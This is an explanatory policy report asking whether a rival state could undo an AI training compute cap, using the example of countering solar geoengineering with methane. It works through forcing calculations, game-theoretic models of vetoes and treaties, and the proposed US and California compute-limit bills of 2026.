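# Can a rival state undo a limit on AI training compute? Lessons from solar geoengineering

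## What are solar geoengineering, a compute cap and a spoiler?

Solar geoengineering is the deliberate cooling of the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back to space. A compute cap is a limit on the computing power that a developer may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The two have almost nothing in common technically, but they may share a political weakness. One state or a group of states can adopt either measure, and an outside state may be able to undo its effect. The outside state would counter solar geoengineering by releasing a warming gas, and a compute cap by buying chips and training the models that the others have agreed not to train.

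Researchers have studied the climate case in some detail, using emission figures and game theory. Work on the AI case is newer, and much of it still consists of policy proposals and draft laws. No established literature connects the two, so the comparison is an illustration, and this report has to show that it is useful.

### Cooling the planet with aerosols

The most studied method is stratospheric aerosol injection. *A Scenario of Solar Geoengineering Governance* (Schenuit, Gilligan and Viswamohanan, 2021) describes it as spraying a fine mist of reflective particles into the stratosphere to imitate the cooling that follows a volcanic eruption. Most versions use a sulphur gas, which turns into tiny droplets that scatter sunlight. The stratosphere lies above the weather, so rain does not wash the droplets out and they stay aloft for about a year. After that they sink, and somebody has to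 replace them.

Climate scientists measure the effect as radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance that an agent causes, in watts per square metre (W/m²). Forcing is positive for greenhouse gases, which warm the planet, and negative for reflective aerosols, which cool it. Doubling carbon dioxide from its pre-industrial level adds about 4 W/m². *Counter-Geoengineering* (de Bolle and Kolemen, 2024) collects studies which find that aerosols would have to reflect around 1.7% of incoming sunlight to cancel that forcing. This is consistent with the 4 W/m² figure, because the Earth absorbs roughly 240 W/m² of sunlight on average, and 1.7% of that is about 4 W/m².

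The direct cost is low. De Bolle and Kolemen cite an estimate of $2.25 billion a year, after $3.5 billion of preparation, compared with about $4 trillion a year to bring the world's net emissions to zero. This comparison somewhat overstates geoengineering's advantage, because aerosols mask warming without removing carbon dioxide. But even if the true cost were ten times the estimate, many governments could afford it.

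The main objections concern risk rather than price. Aerosols could disturb rainfall and slow the recovery of the ozone layer. The world would also come to depend on them. If a large programme stopped suddenly while greenhouse gases remained high, the warming the aerosols had masked would return quickly, at up to 20 times the present rate according to one 2007 modelling study.

David Keith and Douglas MacMartin designed a scheme in 2015 to answer these objections, and called it "temporary, moderate and responsive". It is temporary because the plan ends with no geoengineering at all, and responsive because the operators would adjust the amount as they learned more. Moderate means that the aerosols offset only about half of the growth in human-caused forcing. If forcing were going to rise by 0.5 W/m² over some period, aerosols would cancel 0.25 of it, and the planet would go on warming at a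 slower pace. (De Bolle and Kolemen speak of half the growth in temperature. Temperature follows forcing with a delay, so forcing is the more exact measure.)

In the scenario that de Bolle and Kolemen take from Keith and MacMartin, operators inject small quantities of sulphur: 0.035 million tonnes in the first year, rising by the same amount each year to 0.35 million tonnes in the tenth. At this scale, each million tonnes a year produces 0.6 to 0.8 W/m² of cooling, so the tenth year's injections would produce 0.21 to 0.28 W/m². This means reflecting only about a tenth of one percent of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs.

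Keith and MacMartin chose a low dose to limit side effects, but a low dose is also easier to cancel. Climate writers call this counter-geoengineering, and de Bolle and Kolemen argue that a large gas producer such as Russia could do it for the first few years by letting more methane escape.

### Limiting the computing power behind AI

Developers train an AI model by running it over a very large body of data and making small corrections to its parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. Training consists of arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications. Each operation is one FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

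For language models there is a handy rule of thumb: training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments into which developers cut their text. Each token costs about two operations per parameter to process and another four to work out the corrections. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about

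6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

No single chip can complete a large training run in a useful time. Nvidia's H100, a specialised AI chip from 2022, sustains roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training, so one H100 would need almost 800 years to complete 10²⁵ FLOP. Ten thousand would need about a month, and a hundred thousand would need more than nine months to complete 10²⁷ FLOP. The chips also have to exchange intermediate results constantly, so they need fast links and, in practice, large data centres with a great deal of electricity. Newer chips shorten these times, but large runs still need many chips in large data centres. Chips and power lines, unlike ideas, are physical things, which gives a government that wants to slow AI down an obvious reason to look at compute.

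The simplest compute cap forbids training any model with more than a given number of FLOP. Developers may still use the models they already have, train smaller ones and improve their methods. Better algorithms produce more capable models from the same amount of computation. Researchers use the term "effective compute" for computing power multiplied by these gains. A cap fixed at the same number of FLOP therefore becomes looser every year.

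Another design limits the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give the example of a company that would have to cut capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19%, with the rest going mostly to customers and partly to safety work. They roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration in which AI does the research that improves AI. But a company that doubles its stock of chips could also double its capabilities research and stay within the limit.

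Both designs differ from the compute thresholds that already exist in law. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows developers to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but it presumes that such a model poses systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties to assess and report. A cap would make it illegal to exceed the limit.

### Free riders, free drivers and spoilers

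Economists and political scientists have separate names for the ways in which one actor can upset a common effort.

A free rider enjoys a shared benefit without contributing to it, like a flatmate who uses the washing-up liquid but never buys any. Cutting emissions has this problem because every country gets the cooler climate whether or not it contributed. Free riders make a common effort smaller than it should be, but they do not undo what others have done.

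A free driver can cheaply set an outcome for everyone at the level it prefers, like the person who adjusts the thermostat in a shared office. Schenuit and colleagues, following the economist Martin Weitzman, apply the term to solar geoengineering because it looks cheap and simple enough for a small group to change the climate alone. They report on a role-playing exercise set in 2040, in which nine countries, including India, Egypt and Mexico, reveal that they have been secretly cooling the planet by 0.1 W/m² for three years. The nine say they will expand their programme unless the world agrees on one within two years. Two teams had to advise the great powers on a response, and one listed counter-geoengineering, technology to cancel the cooling, among the options. The exercise had only 16 participants and doesn't predict what governments would do, but it suggests that when some countries start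 cooling the planet, others may soon consider cancelling the effect.

A spoiler is an actor able and willing to undo the benefit of what others do or agree to. Suppose the residents of a street agree to keep quiet after ten so that their children can sleep. One household that plays the drums at midnight can keep the children awake even if everyone else stays quiet.

The word "spoiler" comes from the study of civil wars. The political scientist Stephen Stedman introduced it in *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (1997) for leaders and factions who see a negotiated peace as a threat to their power or interests and use violence to wreck it. Stedman's spoilers therefore act on purpose, and they exist only once there is a peace process to attack. The drummer, by contrast, may simply want to practise and not mean to disturb the sleeping children. The wider sense of the word covers both, but somebody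 who acts to defeat an agreement might stop if the agreement went away, whereas the drummer would have played anyway.

### Where compute caps stand in December 2026

No compute cap appears to be in force anywhere. So far there is only a public request from people inside the industry and a growing number of American bills.

On 28 July 2026, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment. *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the number of signatories had passed 1,200 by the next day. They did not ask any company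 to slow down immediately, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of them want the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. The signatories say that every company and every country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which reflects a fear of outsiders who would keep going.

In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs its own successors without human help. He still called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Amodei runs one of the competing AI companies and has an interest in how such rules turn out. But the worry about rivals is common, and a compute cap has to withstand that objection.

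The most drastic proposal in Congress is Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and review processes in place. Their summary defines the banned systems by what they can do and gives no figure in FLOP. The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere, so the sponsors evidently do not expect a domestic ban to be enough.

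The SAFE AI Act comes closer to a compute cap. Two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives published an outline on 19 November and have since circulated a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development. It would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, to limit how fast companies increase capabilities or to limit "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the most obvious such input, so the center could presumably cap it, but would not have to. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, focus on evaluating models and blocking dangerous ones.

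California may move sooner. On 7 December Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would limit the percentage of compute that the largest developers may devote to frontier AI research and development from 1 April 2027. The limit would cover training, experiments and running AI agents, but the bill does not yet specify the percentage. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, it would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on such work in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. They support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, but they fear that companies will do their research with models below 10²⁵ FLOP, which are exempt. Independent checks on reported compute use would not begin until October 2028, a year and a half after the limit takes effect.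 A separate California bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*.

Even if one of these bills passed with a strict limit and no loopholes, it would not bind a Chinese developer that trains on chips in China. That developer could carry on or buy more chips, and the capped country might give up its lead without preventing anything. Mild solar geoengineering is vulnerable to outsiders in a way that looks similar. But methane cancels the effect of aerosols because both act on the energy balance of the same atmosphere, in opposite directions. Nobody has shown that a rival's data centre acts on a compute cap in this way. Can a rival state undo a cap, or does it do some other kind of damage that might call for other remedies?

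## How could one country cancel another's solar geoengineering, and what would it cost?

A government that objects to another country's aerosols could shoot down the aircraft that release them, but that would be an act of war. It could also try to reverse the aerosols' effect on the climate. *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means* (Parker, Horton and Keith, 2018) was the first serious study of how a state might do this. It distinguishes countervailing methods, which leave the aerosol in place and add something that warms the planet, from neutralising methods, which remove the aerosol or stop it from reflecting sunlight.

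### Adding a warming agent

The right amount of greenhouse gas can restore the energy balance that the aerosols changed, but not the exact climate, because rainfall responds more strongly to a change in sunlight than to an equal change in the greenhouse effect. A planet with both the aerosols and the added gas would be slightly drier than one with neither, although at a mild dose the difference would be too small to notice.

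Parker and colleagues list several industrial gases that a country could release to offset another's cooling. Sulphur hexafluoride, which insulates electrical equipment, and the chlorofluorocarbons once common in refrigerators are extremely strong greenhouse gases, but most of them stay in the air for decades or centuries. Two other gases, HFC-152a and difluoromethane, break down within a few years.

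A more exotic option is to manufacture tiny particles with a metal coating less than 10 nanometres thick. They would let sunlight in and reflect the Earth's heat back down, like the coating on energy-saving windows. Engineers could, to some extent, choose how long the particles stay up without changing how strongly they warm the planet, which is impossible with a gas. Some designs would rise by themselves after an ordinary aircraft released them. Parker and colleagues think some versions might be affordable, but this rests on preliminary analysis.

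### Removing the aerosol

Sulphate droplets are acidic, so a rival's aircraft could spray an alkaline substance that reacts with them. This would reduce the cooling only if the resulting salt reflected less sunlight or fell out of the stratosphere sooner. The rival could also try to make the droplets clump together, because larger ones sink faster. Fine filaments might collect them, or an electric charge might draw them to each other. The rival's aircraft could also follow the geoengineering aircraft and treat each plume before it spreads.

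A state that wanted to follow and neutralise the plumes would need a fleet comparable to the one spraying them. Smith and Wagner (2018), in *Stratospheric aerosol injection tactics and costs in the first 15 years*, asked manufacturers what existing aircraft can do and concluded that none can carry a large load to the necessary height of about 20 kilometres. Their scheme needs a new type of aircraft and about 4,000 flights in the first year, increasing by another 4,000 each year. If the chemistry worked, neutralising the plumes might cost about as much as spraying them, which would be quite cheap, but the proposal remains theoretical.

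Parker and colleagues suspect that neutralising would be the better choice politically. It could reverse the geoengineering exactly, with less room for miscalculation, and other governments might find it less hostile than deliberately releasing a warming gas. However, each neutralising method works only against a particular kind of geoengineering, while a warming gas offsets the global forcing from any kind. A country that produces such a gas also already has a supply of it.

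### When would the threat be credible?

A state can threaten something that it would never actually do, and other states may not believe it. Parker and colleagues suggest three conditions that a method must meet before the threat is credible:

- It must be cheap compared with the damage that the countering state expects from the geoengineering.
- Its side effects on health and the environment must be tolerable.
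- It must last about as long in the atmosphere as the geoengineering agent, or less.

The last condition matters because the other side may stop cooling the planet, and a long-lived warming gas would then keep warming it for centuries. Parker and colleagues compare the large-scale use of sulphur hexafluoride to a "doomsday device", because they put its lifetime at more than 3,000 years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has since adopted a lower figure of 1,000 years in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (2021), but that is still far too long.

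Parker and colleagues do not claim that any known agent meets all three conditions. De Bolle and Kolemen, writing six years later, think methane comes close enough.

### The methane calculation, step by step

De Bolle and Kolemen chose methane because countries already produce it in enormous quantities and could start releasing it immediately. Methane lasts about 12 years in the atmosphere. They use Russia, the second-largest producer of natural gas, as their example, but any group of countries that released the same amount would have the same effect.

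They start with the cooling. The mild scheme injects 0.035 million tonnes of sulphur in its first year, and they take each million tonnes to produce 0.7 W/m²:

0.035 × 0.7 = 0.0245 W/m².

De Bolle and Kolemen say they use the higher end of the range of 0.6 to 0.8, but the value they use, 0.7, is the middle. Using 0.8 would give 0.028 W/m².

Next they need the warming from a tonne of methane, which they work out by way of carbon dioxide. Doubling carbon dioxide from 280 parts per million means adding 280,000 parts per billion (ppb), and this adds 3.7 W/m²:

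3.7 ÷ 280,000 = 1.32 × 10⁻⁵ W/m² per ppb.

The paper gives 10⁻⁴ here, which is ten times too large. This must be a misprint, because the later steps work only with 10⁻⁵, and the IPCC's figure is 1.33 × 10⁻⁵.

One ppb of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere weighs 7.826 million tonnes. In the first year after release, methane warms about 120 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide, so 7.826 million tonnes of methane produce

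120 × 1.32 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 0.0016 W/m².

To cancel the first year's cooling, Russia would therefore have to release

(0.0245 ÷ 0.0016) × 7.826 ≈ 120 million tonnes of methane,

or 0.12 billion tonnes. Russia produced about 0.7 trillion cubic metres of natural gas in 2022. If 95% of that was methane, it weighed about 477 million tonnes, and 120 million is 25% of it. One estimate puts Russia's present leakage at 1.4%, so this could not pass for poor maintenance. With the higher figure for the cooling, the requirement rises to almost 140 million tonnes, or 29% of output.

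The factor of 120 looks like the weakest step, because de Bolle and Kolemen take it from a rough, round number for the first year. The IPCC's tables can be used to check their result without that factor. They list methane's forcing as 3.88 × 10⁻⁴ W/m² per ppb, and each ppb of methane weighs about 2.85 million tonnes. Cancelling 0.0245 W/m² would then take 63 ppb, or 180 million tonnes, which is one and a half times what de Bolle and Kolemen calculate.

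The gap arises because the per-ppb figure in this table leaves out the effects of methane's chemistry, as the IPCC (2021) notes. As methane breaks down, it helps to form ozone and adds water vapour to the stratosphere, and both warm the planet. The same table also gives the total warming from a kilogram of methane over 20 years, including these effects, as 1.98 × 10⁻¹² watt-years per square metre. With a lifetime of 11.8 years, a kilogram of methane spends on average 9.6 of those 20 years in the air. Dividing the total by 9.6 years gives 2.06 × 10⁻¹³ W/m² per kilogram, which lowers the requirement to 119 million tonnes. So 120 million tonnes is about right if one counts the ozone and water vapour, which supply roughly a third of the warming.

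The IPCC's figures also show what the stronger gases would involve. The amounts below are for direct warming only, except for methane.

| Agent | Lifetime in years | Million tonnes in the air to cancel 0.0245 W/m² |
|---|---|---|
| Methane | 11.8 | 120 |
| Difluoromethane | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| HFC-152a | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Sulphur hexafluoride | 1,000 | 1.1 |

Cancelling the cooling would take about a fortieth as much HFC-152a as methane by weight, and HFC-152a disappears almost as fast as the aerosols. But a country would probably have to build new chemical plants to make millions of tonnes of it, whereas Russia could release methane just by opening valves.

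### How long would the cancellation last?

The aerosols last only about a year, so the operators must inject twice as much sulphur in the second year to double the cooling, and five times as much in the fifth year to reach five times the cooling. Methane accumulates, so Russia could roughly offset this growing cooling by releasing the same 120 million tonnes each year.

De Bolle and Kolemen find that this still cancels about 90% of the cooling after five years. In their model, total human-caused forcing reaches 3.37 W/m² with no intervention, 3.25 with the aerosols alone and 3.36 with both aerosols and methane.

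That is somewhat optimistic from the spoiler's point of view. Suppose that Russia releases each year's methane at the start of the year, and that it decays with a 12-year lifetime. In year five, the shares still in the air from the five releases, newest first, add up to

1 + 0.92 + 0.85 + 0.78 + 0.72 ≈ 4.26.

Full cancellation requires 5, so Russia would cancel 85%. If the gas leaks out evenly through the year, Russia would cancel 82% at the end of year five and about 70% by year ten. To cancel everything, it would have to raise the leak to about a third of its gas output in year five and more than 40% in year ten.

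These corrections do not change the basic finding, since a programme that loses more than 80% of its effect has mostly failed. A more important assumption is that the operators keep to their original plan whatever Russia does. But Keith and MacMartin (2015), in *A Temporary, Moderate and Responsive Scenario for Solar Geoengineering*, tied the dose to the growth in human-caused forcing, which would include the forcing from Russia's pipeline methane. Operators who kept to the rule would offset half of that forcing with extra aerosols, so Russia would need twice as much methane, about half of its gas output, to put the world back on its old path. The operators would also be injecting twice as much sulphur as planned. De Bolle and Kolemen consider a larger aerosol programme as a response, but object that it would have larger side effects and would no longer be moderate.

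### Is it cheap?

De Bolle and Kolemen say a country like Russia could do all this at low cost, but they do not price the gas. A quarter of Russian output is 175 billion cubic metres. At an assumed price of $200 per thousand cubic metres, Russia would lose $35 billion a year. Gas prices vary a great deal, and the loss would be $17.5 billion at $100 and $70 billion at $400.

Cooling would cost about $10 billion in total through the fifth year, including aircraft development, whereas five years of leaking gas would cost Russia $175 billion. The two programmes would affect the climate by about the same amount, because Smith and Wagner also plan for 0.025 W/m² of additional cooling each year. They assume sulphur is less effective, so they use 0.1 million tonnes in the first year instead of 0.035 million. Their figure of $2.25 billion a year is an average over 15 years, during which the fleet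 grows from 8 aircraft to 95, and operating costs are only about $310 million in the first year.

Their estimate leaves out the cost of monitoring the climate, for which they mention $3 billion a year as a rough proxy. Even with monitoring included, Russia would pay about seven times as much over five years as the countries doing the cooling.

Parker and colleagues point out that a state deciding whether to counter geoengineering has no particular reason to care what the geoengineering cost. It needs to weigh the cost of countering against the harm it would suffer if it did nothing. Similarly, somebody might sensibly pay thousands for soundproofing against a neighbour's drum kit that cost a few hundred.

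Russia seems to have little to gain from cancelling mild geoengineering. Smith and Wagner's scheme lowers the global temperature by 0.02°C in the first year and 0.1°C in the fifth, compared with what it would otherwise have been. De Bolle and Kolemen suggest that cooling the world by a full degree could cause tens of thousands of additional cold-related deaths in Russia. If we take 40,000 a year as an illustration and assume the effect is proportional, 0.1°C would cause 4,000 deaths a year. At a cost of $35 billion a year, Russia would pay almost $9 million for each death it avoided in the fifth year, and over $40 million in the first. Better heating and hospitals would surely save more lives for the money. Russia might gain in other ways, such as from Arctic shipping, but preventing a tenth of a degree of cooling seems unlikely to be worth more than 1.5% of its annual economic output.

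Russia might vent the gas anyway, for two reasons. The first is that the gas may be worth less than its market price. Russia lost most of its European pipeline trade after 2022, and venting gas that has no buyer costs little more than getting it out of the ground. De Bolle and Kolemen make a weaker version of this argument, that Russia could bear the loss because its gas production had already fallen by more than 16% between 2020 and 2022. But gas that stays in the ground can still be sold later, unlike gas that is vented.

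The other reason is that the programme might grow. If a few years of methane persuaded the operators to give up, Russia would have avoided all the cooling they had planned for later decades, and $175 billion might look like a reasonable price. But if they expanded the programme instead, Russia would soon run out of gas, because cancelling 1 W/m² would take nearly 5 billion tonnes of methane, or about ten years of its entire production. Russia has enough gas to cancel the mild version, which does it little harm, but not a large programme, which might do it serious harm.

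### Health effects

De Bolle and Kolemen write that methane generally has no negative health effects. This is true of breathing it in small concentrations, but methane also helps to form ozone, which near the ground inflames the lungs, makes asthma worse and damages crops. Their calculation depends on this ozone, because without the chemical effects Russia would need 180 million tonnes of methane instead of 120 million.

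An additional 120 million tonnes of methane a year is about a third of what human activity emits now. Methane lasts long enough to spread around the world, so the ozone it helps form would affect people in Russia and in countries friendly to it, as well as in the countries doing the geoengineering. The deaths from ozone would be scattered and hard to attribute, and a ruthless government might accept them. Parker and colleagues give a risk of mass casualties as an example of an intolerable side effect, but it is not obvious whether these deaths would count.

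A remedy that kills people in other countries would certainly weaken the legal case that de Bolle and Kolemen imagine Russia making. They cite a projection that temperature-related deaths in Russia will fall by 89 per 100,000 people by the end of the century, or about 128,000 fewer deaths a year in a population of 144 million. Geoengineering would prevent some of this fall, and Russia might call that an attack on its population and claim self-defence. But under the mild scheme Russia would still be warming at about half the previous pace, so cold-related deaths should still decline, only more slowly. The 128,000 figure also reflects a whole century of warming, not the first five years. A self-defence argument on these grounds would be difficult even if Russia's remedy killed no one abroad.

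### Does Russia gain from warming?

The argument also depends on Russia wanting a warmer world. De Bolle and Kolemen give some evidence that it might. Warming could mean fewer deaths from cold, longer growing seasons in the centre and north, and less ice along the Arctic coast, so ships could pass and companies could reach more oil and gas. They also cite a 2020 study by the consultancy Deloitte estimating that as many as 70 countries could gain economically from warming over the next century.

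The losses are considerable too. De Bolle and Kolemen acknowledge that southern Russia, which has much of the country's best grain land, may become drier. In the summer of 2010 a heatwave and drought killed roughly 55,000 people in Russia and damaged the harvest so badly that the government banned grain exports. Permafrost lies under more than half the country. As it thaws, the ground shifts under buildings, roads and pipelines, including those at the Arctic gas fields that would supply the methane.

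It isn't clear how these gains and losses add up, and they fall on different people. A shipping company in Murmansk and a wheat farmer near Rostov could reasonably disagree about geoengineering. The threat is credible if Russia's leaders believe that the country would gain a lot, even if they are wrong.

### What if both sides stopped?

Methane lasts about ten times as long as the aerosols, so on a strict reading it fails Parker and colleagues' condition on lifetime, though it meets their looser requirement that an agent last "a decade rather than a century". The longer lifetime would matter if the two sides reached a settlement. If Russia closed the valves after five years and the other countries grounded their aircraft, the aerosols would be gone within a year or two, but about 500 million tonnes of the additional methane would remain, with a forcing of about 0.1 W/m². Half of that methane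 would still be there eight years later. In the meantime the world would be slightly warmer than if neither side had done anything.

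## Does the threat of cancellation deter solar geoengineering or start a contest?

A government that knows a rival can cancel the cooling from its aerosols might release none, or it might release more to outweigh the rival's response. Economists and political scientists have used game theory to work out when each is likely. Much depends on who has to commit first, how far apart the countries' preferred temperatures are, and what each side pays.

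### The free driver and the veto

In the original free-driver problem, no country can cancel another's geoengineering. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, describes the problem as the near-opposite of free riding, because the world gets too much of something instead of too little. Suppose five countries would like 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3°C of cooling. If each acts as it likes, the planet cools by 3°C, because the other four can't reverse any of the cooling.

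Weitzman's remedy is to require a supermajority vote for more cooling. If a degree too much cooling hurts a country three times as badly as a degree too little, extra cooling is worthwhile only when at least three-quarters of the countries want it. The five countries would then stop at 0.5°C, since only three of them want more. The country that wants 3°C would have a reason to ignore that limit. Finus and Furini, in *Global Climate Governance in the Light of Geoengineering*, object that Weitzman does not explain how countries would come to accept such a rule, or what they could do about a country that ignored it.

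Counter-geoengineering lets the others subtract. Parker and colleagues show how this could change the outcome with a game of two moves. State A decides whether to cool the planet. State B sees what A has done and decides whether to cancel it. They assume that:

- A would most like to cool without interference, and would rather do nothing than have its cooling cancelled.
- B would most like A to do nothing, but if A does cool, B would rather cancel the cooling than live with it.

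A can predict that B will cancel any cooling, so A does nothing rather than pay for no effect. B prevents the cooling without releasing any gas, which is why Parker and colleagues say that a credible threat amounts to a veto.

B might use its veto well, lifting it once A had made solid commitments to cut emissions. But a single country could also misuse a veto by blocking cooling that almost every other country wanted, or by demanding concessions for allowing it.

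### What could break the veto?

A may not know what B prefers. Given the price of the gas, Russia might well prefer to live with mild cooling, but it could still threaten to cancel it, hoping that A would back down. A might call the bluff, or mistake a serious threat for a bluff.

B could try to remove the doubt by committing itself in advance, for example with a law requiring it to open the valves as soon as anyone's aerosols reach the stratosphere. But if A committed itself first, B's threat would come too late to change A's decision. If each committed itself without knowing that the other had, both would have to go ahead. Parker and colleagues fear this sort of brinkmanship and warn that it could continue after deployment, with each side escalating in the hope that the other will give up.

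The veto would also fail if it were kept secret, because A has to know about the threat before it decides. De Bolle and Kolemen stress that a country could release methane at any moment with virtually no warning. That makes methane useful for surprising a rival, but it doesn't by itself make methane a good deterrent.

The most basic problem is that the deterrent works only if B chooses after A. *Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering* (Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz, 2019) analyzes Parker and colleagues' game with the same preferences but different timing. If B has to choose first, or if both choose at once, A cools and B warms, because A prefers to cool whatever B does. If B is not warming the planet, A gets the outcome it likes best, and if B is warming it, A's aerosols offset at least some of the damage. B knows that A will cool either way, so it warms.

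It is hard to see why B would have it. A country can release a warming gas before anyone has released an aerosol. Aerosols also fall out of the stratosphere in about a year, so A has to decide every year whether to continue. Real programmes would also grow gradually. Parker and colleagues point out that the two states might negotiate for months or years before either programme had a clear effect on the climate, whereas leaders in a nuclear crisis may have minutes. This slower pace makes a sudden disaster less likely, but it also means no single move would settle the dispute.

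### A model with temperatures and costs

Parker and colleagues' states can only act or not act. Heyen and colleagues let each country choose how much to cool or warm the planet, and both choose at the same time. Their model has three equations:

T = gA + gB

benefit to country i = −(b/2)(Ti − T)²

cost to country i = (c/2)gi²

The symbols mean the following:

- T is the change in global temperature that the two countries cause together, compared with no intervention.
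- gA and gB are the changes that A and B each try to cause. A negative number is cooling and a positive number is warming.
- The letter i stands for either country, so gi is its own intervention and Ti is the temperature change it would like best.
- b measures how much a country suffers when the temperature is not the one it wants.
- c measures how expensive it is to intervene.

A country's benefit is zero when it gets exactly the temperature it wants and negative otherwise. This loss grows with the square of the gap, so being two degrees off is four times as bad as being one degree off. The cost of intervening grows with the square of the intervention's size. A country's payoff is its benefit minus the cost of only its own intervention, but the resulting temperature affects both countries.

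Each country adds to its intervention until the cost of adding a little more equals the benefit. It therefore closes a fixed share, b/(b + c), of the gap between the temperature it wants and the temperature it would get if it did nothing.

Heyen and colleagues measure disagreement by Δ, which is half the difference between the two preferred temperatures. If M is the average of the two preferences, the threshold is

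Δ = −M ÷ (2b/c + 1).

At the threshold, A acting alone would cool the planet by exactly as much as B wants. Below it, B wants more cooling than A provides, so nobody has any use for a warming gas. Above it, A cools the planet more than B wants, and B will use a warming gas if it has one. Otherwise, B has to accept the extra cooling.

### A worked case

If b = 2, c = 1 and the average preference is −2°C, the threshold is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4°C. If Δ is 2.5°C, A wants 4.5°C of cooling and B wants 0.5°C of warming. These numbers are large so that the conflict is easy to see.

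If B cannot counteract, A closes two-thirds of its gap and cools the planet by 3°C. A is then 1.5°C short of what it wants, so its payoff is

−(1.5)² − ½(3)² = −2.25 − 4.5 = −6.75.

B pays nothing but is 3.5°C away from its preferred temperature, so its payoff is −(3.5)² = −12.25.

If B has a warming gas, it would respond to A's 3°C of cooling by adding 2.3°C of warming, which closes two-thirds of its own 3.5°C gap. A would then want to raise its cooling to 4.6°C, B would raise its warming to 3.4°C, and so on. This stops only when A is cooling by 5.8°C and B is warming by 4.2°C. In the model, A and B foresee this and go straight to those levels, which is the climate clash.

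The countries can avoid the clash by signing a treaty. Under a moratorium treaty, neither intervenes. Under a deployment treaty, they choose the cooling that gives the highest joint payoff, which here is 0.89°C from each.

| Outcome | Temperature change | A's payoff | B's payoff | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free driver | −3.0°C | −6.75 | −12.25 | −19.0 |
| Climate clash | −1.6°C | −25.2 | −13.2 | −38.5 |
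| Moratorium treaty | 0 | −20.25 | −0.25 | −20.5 |
| Deployment treaty | −1.8°C | −7.8 | −5.6 | −13.4 |

The clash and the deployment treaty produce almost the same climate, but in the clash the countries spend about 32 times as much on intervention, mostly to undo each other's work.

The table also shows why A refuses any treaty until B can counteract. Without a treaty, A gets −6.75, compared with −7.8 under a deployment treaty and −20.25 under a moratorium. Once B can counteract, refusing leads to the clash, where A gets −25.2, so A would accept either treaty, as would B.

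A would rather sign the deployment treaty, and B the moratorium. Heyen and colleagues assume that the moratorium wins when the countries disagree, because doing nothing is the status quo and people may judge harm from intervening more harshly than harm from not intervening. The threat then stops the free driver and helps B a great deal, but the joint payoff is −20.5, slightly worse than the −19 when B had no gas.

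A could fix this by paying B. A gains about 12.4 if they sign the deployment treaty instead of the moratorium, and B loses about 5.3, so any payment between those amounts would leave both better off. Heyen and colleagues leave such payments out because voters often dislike them. That seems reasonable for a first model, but the gains are large enough that the two governments would probably at least discuss a payment.

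B also gets a lower payoff in the clash than under the free driver. Without a treaty, B would be better off if it had never acquired the gas, but once it has the gas, it cannot credibly promise not to use it. Heyen and colleagues show that this happens whenever b/c is more than about 1.6.

### How often does the threat help?

Heyen and colleagues also estimated realistic values. For b they used a finding that economic growth is highest at a local average temperature of about 13°C, and applied it to an economy the size of the United States. For c they used published estimates of what aerosols would cost. This gives b = $17.95 billion and c = $8.35 billion, both per degree squared and per year, and they set the average preference at −2.1°C. Their formulas then give roughly these outcomes:

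| Disagreement Δ | Outcome if B cannot counteract | Outcome if B can counteract | Effect on joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4°C | Both cool | Both cool | None |
| 0.4 to 0.9°C | Free driver | Climate clash | Worse |
| 0.9 to 1.0°C | Free driver | Deployment treaty | Better |
| 1.0 to 1.8°C | Deployment treaty | Deployment treaty | None |
| 1.8 to 2.0°C | Deployment treaty | Moratorium treaty | Worse |
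| 2.0 to 2.9°C | Free driver | Moratorium treaty | Worse |
| Above 2.9°C | Free driver | Moratorium treaty | Better |

With these values, the ability to counteract makes the two countries jointly better off only when their disagreement is within a very narrow band around 1°C or is enormous. The result for moderately large disagreements depends on the assumption that the countries choose the moratorium over the deployment treaty. If they instead chose the deployment treaty whenever both would accept it, the ability to counteract would help for all disagreements above 2°C.

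The estimate of b is probably too low. It implies that being a degree away from the ideal temperature costs an economy the size of the United States only $9 billion a year, or 0.05% of output. Heyen and colleagues count a single year's loss, but a year of slower growth leaves an economy smaller in later years too. In their model, a higher b makes the clash less likely and makes some kind of treaty almost certain once B can counteract.

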